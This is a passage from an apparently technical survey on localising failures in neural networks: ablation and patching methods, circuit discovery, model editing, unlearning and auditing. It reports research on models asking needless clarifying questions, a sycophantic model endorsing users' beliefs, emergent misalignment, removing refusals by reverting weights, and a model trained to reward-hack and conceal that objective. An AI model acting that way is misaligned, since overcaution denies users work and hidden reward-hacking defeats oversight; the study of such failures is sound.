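In zero ablation, z₂ is 0. In mean ablation, it is the component's average value over a reference set of inputs. In resample ablation, it is the component's value on some other input. Activation patching is the same operation as resample ablation, but the experimenter usually chooses another input that closely matches the first.

The table shows these methods applied to the failing run of the braking system, where the sum is −0.2. For mean ablation, it uses averages over the clear-weather city, where detector drops are rare and the −0.8 bias is common, and over the foggy city, where drops are common and the bias is rare.

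| Replacement value | Sum after replacing A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.7 | **0.6** | **0.3** | −0.8 |
| Mean, clear-weather city | **0.25** | −0.17 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mean, foggy city | −0.15 | **0.07** | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Value from the normal run | **0.3** | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The car brakes only in the cases in bold. Zero ablation identifies B and C, because deleting either one makes the car brake, while deleting A or D makes the failure worse. It tests what removing a component would achieve, so it comes closest to controllability. But because it tests only removal, it can't show that raising D to 0.9 would also have prevented the failure.

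Patching from the normal run singles out A because the other three components have the same values in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. Patching between a failure and a success therefore applies the variability criterion, whether or not the researcher intends it.

Mean ablation also applies the variability criterion, but across a reference set. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation, so mean ablation can't show any effect for a component that never varies over the reference set. This is why the choice of city changes the answer from A to B.

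None of these calculations uses information about who set a component or who knows about it, so none applies lack of control or ignorance as a criterion. A researcher could still use either one to choose among the results.

Each replacement value has a drawback. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments but concedes that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* considers zero principled only for units that are normally at 0. The mean can be just as artificial. If the joint activity of two neurons always falls on a circle, their mean is its centre, a state the network never enters.

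Resampling uses only values that the component actually takes, and its results can differ from those of averaging. In the foggy city, if we replace A's value with its average, 0.55, the car doesn't brake. If we draw A's value from a random drive, one draw in ten gives 1.0 and the car brakes.

### How much the choice matters in real networks

The best-studied example is a task called indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom threw the ball to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. In 2023 a team found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

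In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used resampled values instead of means, or ablated every word position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Resampled values consistently gave lower scores than means. Even with the settings fixed, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts, which matters when explaining a particular error.

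Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true circuit should have been clear. At each position in a text, the program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input, so resample ablation of that connection changes nothing. Zero ablation of it breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three search algorithms had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined it using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms.

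That connection is necessary but constant, like the bias in the braking system. The replacement value sets the contrast. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, and researchers have to decide whether working out positions is part of what they want to explain.

Later work has also found that a circuit's score can depend on the replacement values used. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for circuits by patching in values from an altered prompt, then retested some of them with mean ablation. On a code-documentation completion task, circuits from two models scored 0.00 in the retest, while one from a third model still scored 0.92. The circuits that still scored well under mean ablation generally kept most of the network, as we'd expect, because a smaller circuit leaves more of the network to be filled with replacement values.

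The choice of ablation method sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had picked up a pattern of adding an extra one to every sum. Ablating the responsible heads made the model give the ordinary sum, whether the ablation was zero, mean or tailored to each prompt. An effect that appears under all three methods is more convincing than one that appears under only one.

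### Patching in two directions

An experimenter with a successful input s and a failing input f can start from either input. The notation Y(f, M(s)) means the output on f when component M has the value it takes on s.

- Denoising restores the component: Y(f, M(s)) − Y(f).
- Noising breaks it: Y(s) − Y(s, M(f)).

Denoising and noising both give A a score of 0.5 in the braking system, because the system only adds its components' contributions. The two methods can give different scores when components interact. Suppose a different car brakes if either of two detectors fires, and neither fires on the failing input. Restoring one detector makes the car brake, so denoising gives each detector full credit. Breaking one detector in the successful run changes nothing, because the other still fires, so noising gives neither any credit. If the car needed both detectors to fire, the results would be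 reversed.

Denoising therefore identifies single repairs, and noising identifies single faults that would reproduce the failure. Yaacov and colleagues distinguished these two goals in their work on simulated car crashes.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions differ by exactly an interaction term:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

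interaction = Y(s) − Y(f, M(s)) − Y(s, M(f)) + Y(f)

For the car with two detectors, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which turns a denoising effect of 1 into a noising effect of 0. The interaction shrinks when the two inputs are very similar, and is zero when the later parts of the network only add the component's contribution to the contributions of everything that bypasses it.

Rank correlation measures how similarly the two directions rank the attention heads of language models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.996 on a task whose two prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15 for the three-name version.

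Noising and denoising disagree more about some kinds of head than others. In GPT-2 small, the head with the largest denoising effect, 2.575, helps copy the right name into the output. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Denoising misses heads that detect a repeated name, because restoring one of them does nothing unless the heads that use its signal are also working. An engineer who runs only one of the two methods will overlook one of these groups.

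Most published patching experiments don't compare failures with successes. A typical one patches between "The manager" and "The managers" in a model that picks the right verb for both, and finds components that vary with the noun's grammatical number. In the braking system, the equivalent would be patching between a pedestrian and an empty road when the car handles both correctly. That would give useful background on how the car recognises pedestrians, but it wouldn't show why the car failed to stop.

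### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (z₂ − z₁) × gradient of m with respect to z

The gradient measures potential control, as it did for Levin and colleagues' filters. In the braking system all four gradients are 1, so the gradient alone can't distinguish the components. The difference between the two runs measures variability, and is 0.5 for A and 0 for the rest. The product of the gradient and the difference is high only if the component changed and the output was sensitive to it.

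*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, by Leino, Sen and colleagues, averages the gradient over a chosen set of images and does not use the difference between runs. Instead, it compares two outputs. To explain why an image classifier chose "sports car" rather than "convertible", it takes the gradient of the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score. The most influential unit responded to the part of the picture with the car's hard top.

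They also checked whether choosing the most active units would be enough. They could match the original network at recognising a class by keeping as few as 1% of a layer's units when they chose them by influence, but they needed at least half when they chose by activity. A component can be very active during a failure without contributing to it.

A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can mislead when the real change is large. Suppose the car's brake pressure equals the sum when the sum is above 0, and is 0 otherwise. On the failing input the sum is −0.2, so a tiny change to A leaves the pressure at 0. The gradient is therefore 0, and attribution patching gives A a score of 0, although fully restoring A would raise the pressure to 0.3.

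Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient at several steps between the two inputs. As A rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the gradient is 0 for the first 40% of the way and 1 for the remaining 60%. The average is 0.6, and multiplying it by the change in A, 0.5, gives the correct answer of 0.3.

Researchers often apply both methods to edges, the connections between components. Patching a component changes what every later part receives from it, while patching an edge changes what just one of them receives. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends integrated gradients on edges (EAP-IG) as its default. All of these methods approximate patching between two inputs, so they apply the same criterion.

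### From scores to circuits

One way to turn a ranking of parts into a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring edges. Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) is more laborious. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time, and permanently deletes the edge if the output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's. The remaining edges form the circuit.

We can run the same procedure on the four components of the failing car, checking at each step whether the car still fails to brake. If we replace removed components with their values from the normal run, the procedure deletes B, C and D and keeps A. If we replace them with zeros, the result depends on the order in which we test the components. If we test B and C first, we keep both, since removing either makes the car brake, and then delete A and D. If we test A and D first, we delete everything, because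 the car also fails to brake when the sum is 0.

The extra work can produce more accurate circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of equal size in several language models. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits reached 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to do comparably well.

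A third approach gives every component an adjustable dial and trains the dials together. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), by Arora, Acharya and colleagues, each component's value becomes

α × (its own value) + (1 − α) × (its value on another input)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At each training step the method draws a random circuit size k, sets the dials so that they add up to k, and adjusts the components' scores to preserve the model's answer. The result is a single ranking from which researchers can read off circuits of any size. The comparison is still between two inputs.

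Arora and colleagues then use the same technique to compare two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and an Instruct version that refuses some requests. They find that returning 1% of the Instruct version's weights to their base values removes the refusals while preserving the model's capabilities. Unlike comparing inputs, comparing versions can reveal a flaw that is present in every run.

### Averaging over random ablations

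The scores so far mostly describe what happens when one part changes and the rest of the network is intact. We can instead ablate many random sets of components and fit a linear regression that predicts the output from what each set removed:

predicted output = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is 1 if the experimenter removed the corresponding component and 0 otherwise. The weight w is then that component's average effect across many states of the rest of the network.

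For the failing car, random zero ablations give weights of −0.5 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C and −0.6 for D. Random patches from the normal run give 0.5 for A and 0 for the others. Regression changes the background against which we test each component, but the replacement value still determines which criterion we apply.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method that needs no regression. They patch random sets of heads and score each head by the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. They compare only sets of equal size, since larger sets do more damage whichever heads they contain. As a result, a head with no role may not score exactly 0, because leaving it out of a set makes room for another head. Each set also requires a run of the model, so for large models they train a faster method,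 JuntaLearner, that learns which sets are worth testing.

### Backup components

Testing components in sets matters because networks can compensate for damage. For example, the braking system might have a fifth component, E, that contributes 0 while C is active and −0.5 when C is set to 0. The sum on the failing input is still −0.2. If we set only C to 0, E makes up for the missing −0.5 and the car still doesn't brake, so C looks irrelevant. E looks irrelevant too, since it is already at 0. Setting both to 0 raises the sum to 0.3, and the car brakes.

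GPT-2 small has backups like this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads that copy the right name lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects would suggest. It also proves that measuring each component in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

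Their remedy is to measure each head twice:

backup score = size of its ablation effect with the main heads removed − size of its ablation effect with them present

This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the first figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted. But analysts must already know the main heads to use it, and they often don't when a failure is new.

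*Slaying the Hydra* describes a different remedy, holding later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. In the car example, holding E at 0 while removing C would make the car brake. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads at first scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held later components fixed, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60. The remedy doesn't always help, since holding every eligible component fixed made the circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama by all three of the paper's measures.

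Whether to hold the backups fixed depends on the purpose of the ablation. If an engineer deletes C from the five-part car, the car still doesn't brake. Ordinary ablation is therefore the right test under controllability, and C alone isn't worth changing. Someone who wants to know what suppressed the brakes that day needs to ablate C with the backups held fixed, because C suppressed them and E did nothing.

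Real backups also don't behave as simply as E. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied four supposed backups that behave much like the main heads. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were not working. Removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but removing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The remaining heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed.

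### The choice of unit

Every method also starts from a list of candidates. Mueller and colleagues' survey divides them into directions that mix many neurons and units that researchers can read directly from the network, such as layers, heads and neurons. A researcher can test n neurons one by one, but they form 2ⁿ possible groups. Directions are harder still because finding them takes an extra tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder.

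Patching coarse units doesn't separate the components that changed from those that didn't. If the detector and the encoder, A and D, belonged to one layer, that layer would contribute 1.6 on the normal input and 1.1 on the failing one. Patching it would make the car brake, but a team that could patch only whole layers couldn't tell that the encoder hadn't changed.

Sparse autoencoders offer finer units. They rewrite a layer's activity as a sum:

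activity = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + error

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength. Researchers can ablate, patch or take gradients of the strengths as they would for neurons. Replacing a strength with zero is more natural here than elsewhere, because most strengths are usually 0. The error is what the autoencoder does not capture. Arora and colleagues score it separately. If a failure depends mainly on the error, no named feature will explain it.

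The output measure, m, also affects which features a method finds. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* discusses a small model that continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had measured effects on the next word and found a feature for "what comes next in a sequence", with nothing leading into it. When *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* instead measured effects on that feature, it found a chain that the earlier circuit had omitted, running from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

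However, finer units don't have to be learned ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims in its title that plain neurons can give small circuits.

### What the benchmark measures

With so many options, researchers needed a common test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Its circuit track replaces everything outside a proposed circuit with values from a paired input and measures faithfulness:

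f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing intact)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing intact))

Here m is the logit difference. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit gives the right answer as large a logit advantage as the full model does. The benchmark computes f for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the network to all of it, then summarises the resulting curve as CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

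CPR rewards finding components that help the model answer correctly, while CMD also requires finding those that hurt its performance. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything a model does, including unwanted behaviour, so CMD is the more relevant score for explaining failures.

In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching of edges did very well on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small (CMD of 0.02) but poorly in Qwen-2.5 (0.49). The poor result could be because the method tests edges one at a time, or because it was so slow that the experimenters used fewer examples. Circuits found by patching between paired inputs beat those found with mean ablation, as expected, since the benchmark also tests circuits by patching between paired inputs.

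CPR scores have since risen quickly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several methods raised the score for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification from 1.85, for EAP-IG, to 2.43. By September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average of 5.6 across models and tasks, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

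A CPR above 1 means that some circuits are more strongly biased towards the right answer than the full model is. Arora and colleagues note that this overshoot can hide poor faithfulness at other circuit sizes, and that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, just because f must rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the network to all of it.

*Slaying the Hydra* retested Matryoshka attribution's circuits on the benchmark's public data and found that the method's higher CPR came mostly from overshoot. The CMD figures average about 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. So the leaderboard's top method is very good at finding components that strengthen correct answers but much worse at reproducing what the model does.

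Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures relevant to switching a behaviour off. "Kill" is how much performance the model loses when they patch the circuit itself, and "net" is kill minus the damage to other tasks. The averages below cover attention heads in three models on five tasks and give small circuits more weight.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
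| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner does only slightly better than plain patching here, even though plain patching ignores interactions. Its clearer advantage is speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

The benchmark's second track tests whether researchers can locate a specific concept, such as the carried digit in an addition. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, and a method trained on examples of the concept did best.

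Neither track tests explanations of failure directly. The circuit track uses only models that get at least 75% of a task right, and the concept track drops every example the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the concept track to cases where models fail. Until someone does, a high score is evidence that a method can find the parts behind a model's right answers, but using the score to support an explanation of failure requires assuming that the method would do as well on wrong answers.

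## Does localising a failure help to fix it?

To debug a network, engineers have to find the part responsible for a failure, change it, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Localisation methods help directly with only the first step.

The final check is difficult because nobody can run a language model on every possible input. Engineers can instead show that, on a chosen set of inputs, the failure has gone and everything else works as before. They don't need to identify a single cause to do this. If changing either of two attention heads would stop a failure without side effects, an engineer can change whichever is easier without deciding which one was the real cause.

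*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the part of a language model that carries a fact is not always the best place to change that fact. Many researchers had assumed that the best place to change a behaviour is the part that carries it.

### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that looks for the layers where a model carries a fact. In one example, a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923. The experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The experimenter then runs the noisy prompt again, but restores a few neighbouring layers to their original activity:

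tracing effect = P(Seattle | noise, layers restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Dividing this increase by the total fall gives a fraction. If restoring the layers raised the probability to 0.462, the fraction would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. Restoring the layers is denoising, in the terms used earlier for patching.

Before 2023, researchers found that the average effect was largest in fairly early layers and used this result to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, makes a small, calculated change to one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. A related method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

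### Where the edits worked

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

ROME generally did not work better on facts with a larger tracing effect at the edited layer, as it should have if tracing showed where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its changes, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

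These figures probably make tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most edits succeeded and scores varied too little within a layer to give tracing much to predict. Much of the 94.7% may reflect how badly ROME does at the last layer.

The wider tests are more convincing. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems:

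- inserting a false fact
- making the model give the answer it had given to the noisy prompt
- erasing a fact
- making the model more confident of a fact
- making the model give the right answer to the noisy prompt

The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average here, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 even on the last problem, which closely resembles causal tracing. The main result also held for a second model, a second set of facts, and a localisation method that used zeros instead of noise. However, both models are small and old by current standards, and simple facts may not be typical of everything a model learns.

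### Why tracing and editing disagree

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can therefore override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this somewhat puzzling, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a model.

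The braking system is similar. Patching from the normal run singles out the detector, A, but raising any of the four components far enough makes the car brake, so we can't use the patching scores to predict which repairs will succeed. Patching correctly identifies what changed, while the repairs show what would have been enough to make the car brake.

This also means that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour comes from. For example, Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier research, they picked the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to each head's output. The model became more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

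That result alone doesn't show that those 16 heads control truthfulness. When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, instead of using a fixed vector, random sets often did as well as the chosen one, and nearly as well as fine-tuning heads throughout the model. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these were each enough on their own, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

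The random heads had looked useless only because the original edit was a poor one for them. To show that a component is special, an engineer needs to put as much effort into editing other components and find that those edits don't work.

*From Latents to Wires* (2026) disputes how far Hase and colleagues' finding extends. It argues that edits should target the components that produce the unwanted output while the model runs, and it looks for these with a quick gradient estimate followed by a causal test. But causal tracing also measures activity while the model runs, so that can't explain why one method would guide edits better than the other, and the causal test is probably more important.

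### Stopping an answer or removing the information

Location may matter more for removing information from a model, which researchers call unlearning, than for changing the model's answer. For example, a company might want to remove people's phone numbers from a model that had memorised them.

Researchers usually can't check whether an unlearning method changes the right weights, because they don't know which ones hold the information. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing which weights would hold it. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and trained a model on their personal details, letting each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used several methods to remove the details of three groups, and scored each method by how well its changes distinguished the weights that held those details from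 the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

SimNPO was the existing method that best stopped Boglioni and colleagues' smaller model from giving out email addresses, but it scored only 0.515. They also built an "oracle", a simple method for which they specified the weights to change. It scored 0.915 but was only slightly better than SimNPO at stopping the answers. So a method can suppress an answer very well while mostly missing the weights behind it, which fits what Hase and colleagues found.

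The difference appeared when the experimenters tried to bring the information back by fine-tuning each model on other people's details and then prompting it 200 times. The oracle's models leaked the email addresses of the fewest people. This is some evidence that editing the right weights makes a repair last, but SimNPO and the oracle did equally well on details made up of numbers. The two methods also use different training objectives, so location wasn't the only difference between them. And ordinary training doesn't confine information to chosen weights, so there may often be no such precise target.

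*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests why the location of an edit could affect its robustness. If an edit only blocks the components that extract a fact from the model's activity, someone may find another way to extract it. The paper therefore hypothesises that editing the earlier layers where the model looks up the fact is more robust.

Side effects are another reason to care where an edit goes. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods guided by causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts, and it picks out individual neurons instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* offers a likely explanation, which is that circuits made of whole components overlap a lot between tasks, so changing a circuit for one task may affect others. But neurons aren't an easy solution, because circuits made of neurons vary between examples of the same task.

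Some of the collateral damage from unlearning depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. Models with less overlap between their representations of different knowledge consistently achieved a better balance between forgetting what they should and keeping the rest. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the choice of which weights to update as separate from the unlearning objective, and as one that may need to change during unlearning.

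### Debugging with features

The results are more encouraging when researchers choose components for their effect on a behaviour and then test that effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They began with a model that the company had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also started to behave badly in unrelated ways, a problem known as emergent misalignment.

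Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of answers in which the model behaved well in one attempt at a prompt and badly in another. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder, typically one with about two million features, had contributed to an answer, with the feature's average activity as the replacement value. A feature gets a high score if it was unusually active and increasing its activity would have made the answer more likely. They subtracted each feature's score for the good answer from its score for the bad one, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

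Ordinary patching couldn't have made this comparison, because both answers follow the same prompt. Each feature has the same activity on that prompt whichever answer follows, so swapping the values would change nothing. The features differ in how strongly they favour the bad answer over the good one.

They then tested the 100 features by weakening each one in the misaligned model and strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model. Many of these changes reduced or increased the bad behaviour. For comparison, they picked 100 features using only the variability criterion, here how much a feature's activity differed between the two models. Fewer of those features affected the behaviour, and the average effect was smaller.

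A second experiment used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both experiments. It responds to heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it in well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

This is good evidence that the method finds features that control a failure, because the experimenters changed the features and measured what happened. Changing them isn't yet a repair, because the tests measured only the bad behaviour. Weakening a feature that responds to political argument might well make the model worse at ordinary writing about politics.

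The best feature to change may also be one that has become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features that weakened most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several were connected with being a helpful assistant and causally linked to good behaviour, so an engineer looking only for features to remove would have missed them.

### A repair and its side effects

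Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, followed one failure through all three tasks. They gave language models short instructions such as "Ship the Sam draft now", along with a list of three items. The models were supposed to act if only one item fitted and ask a question if the instruction was ambiguous. Many models asked even when the instruction was clear. A fixed rule, used in place of a human supervisor, marked these needless questions, and two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with it.

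The study needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted correctly, and only five of thirteen candidates did both. In each of the five, the experimenters found a direction in the activity of one layer that predicted whether the model was about to ask. Shifting the activity along that direction turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. Random directions changed at most 1 in 74, but the experimenters tested them only with a smaller shift, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The same small shift along the predictive direction worked 75% of the time in one model, but only 12% to 20% of the time in the other four.

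Zavattari and colleagues also found a separate direction that showed whether the instruction was ambiguous. In four of the models, it correctly marked the instruction as clear even when the model went on to ask. Changing this direction in two of those models had almost no effect on whether they asked. The models were already recognising ambiguity correctly, so the obvious repair of making them better at it would have targeted the wrong part.

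A temporary repair was tested on one of the five models, Qwen2.5-3B. It changed the model's activity only when the model registered an instruction as clear but was about to ask a question anyway. In three runs of 200 new instructions, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. As a small side effect, the model asked two to four fewer of the roughly 93 questions it should have asked, and acted on those ambiguous instructions instead. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made matters worse in all three runs.

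A permanent repair meant changing the weights, so Zavattari and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the same corrections. Training changed only the layers around the located direction in one version and every layer in the other. To pass, a repair had to halve both the supervisor's interventions and a broader measure of the supervisor's workload. It also had to lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general abilities.

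| Model | Changes near the located direction | Changes in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 runs | failed 3 of 3, losing 11–14 legitimate questions |
| gemma-2-2b | failed its only run, never asking at all | passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | failed 3 of 3, losing 12–15 legitimate questions | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | failed 3 of 3, losing 51–92 legitimate questions | passed 2 of 3 |
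| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

The localised repair passed 4 of 13 runs, compared with 9 of 13 for changes in all layers, even though the located direction had controlled the behaviour in all five models. On Qwen, localisation clearly helped, and the broader repair made the model start repeating questions that the user had already answered. On most of the other models, the broader repair worked better.

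Narrow repairs failed in Gemma. With changes in only 3 of its 26 layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections, and with changes in 8 to 12, it learned never to ask for clarification. It needed changes in 18 layers to learn to act on clear instructions and still ask about ambiguous ones. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which repair would suit a new model, and both failed.

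### Testing the repair itself

The part that carries a behaviour may not be the best part to change, so an engineer who wants to control the behaviour has to test changes directly. Localisation still helps by suggesting where to start, but a patching score from an intact network can't establish which change will work, partly because other components may compensate once the change is permanent.

A useful test includes failures that the engineer didn't use to design the repair, similar cases that call for the opposite response, and unrelated tasks. These roughly check whether control is probable, specific and stable, as Ross's account requires. The opposite cases matter most for gemma, because its localised repair acted on all 100 ambiguous instructions as well as all 100 clear ones. If the test had included only clear instructions, the repair would have looked perfect.

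The engineer should also try the same kind of repair elsewhere, or across the whole network. Without that comparison, a successful repair shows that the chosen component is one place to fix the failure, but not that it is the best place.

### Faults outside the network

Sometimes no component needs fixing. Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study a different failure, in which models asked a question, received the answer, and asked again. This happened in 45% to 67% of cases across three models. The surrounding software caused it by not showing the model its own earlier question. When the experimenters included that question, the failure disappeared in both models they retested. Editing the weights might have hidden the problem, but could also have stopped the models from asking again when they had good reason to.

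Training data can be at fault too. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 people who build machine learning systems. The interviewers described a hypothetical classifier that tells blind people which room they are in, and asked each participant whether it was ready to use. Its training images came from the web and showed bright, smart rooms, while its users would take everyday photographs at home.

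Most participants worked by trial and error. They suggested changing the network's design, its training settings or its data, then retraining it to see whether it improved. Only three tested their ideas in another way, such as by covering part of an image. Some used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, but participants hardly used other debugging methods from research. Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to people not knowing about them.

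Retraining a network to test an idea takes a lot of compute, but it tests controllability directly. It also covers causes that component-level methods can't. An engineer might find the neurons that respond poorly to dim photographs, but would probably still need dim photographs to train them.

In other cases the standard is unclear. One participant pointed out that what people call a kitchen or a dining room depends on the person and the culture. If a label doesn't match what users mean, the fix is to change the label.

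These interviews concerned image classifiers in 2023, and teams working on language models today may do things differently. Still, only two participants worried about how well the classifier would work if conditions such as lighting changed. Comparing the network's activity on right and wrong answers wouldn't have alerted the others to this risk, because the test images also came from the web.

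## What can localisation show an auditor?

An auditor examines a model on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public. Developers usually start debugging because they have seen a failure and want to stop it, but an auditor may start without one. The auditor has to find out whether anything is wrong, whether it happens regularly, and sometimes who could have prevented it. Auditors often can't change the model, and some can only send it prompts.

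The main localisation methods are hard to use when an auditor is looking for an unknown fault. Activation patching from a success to a failure needs one run of each kind, and the auditor has no failing run. An inspector who has only seen the car stop for pedestrians has no failure to compare with those successes, and may not suspect that a component like the suppressing head exists.

The lack-of-control criterion doesn't help much either, because the auditor set none of the components. It becomes useful when the auditor applies it to the developer and asks which components the developer set, which were left to training, and whether the developer could have done otherwise. To answer these questions, the auditor needs records of people's decisions as well as access to the network.

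### A planted objective

Researchers test auditing methods with auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. In the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward-hack and to conceal this objective. Reward-hacking means seeking a high score from whatever grades the model's answers instead of doing what the grading was meant to encourage. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

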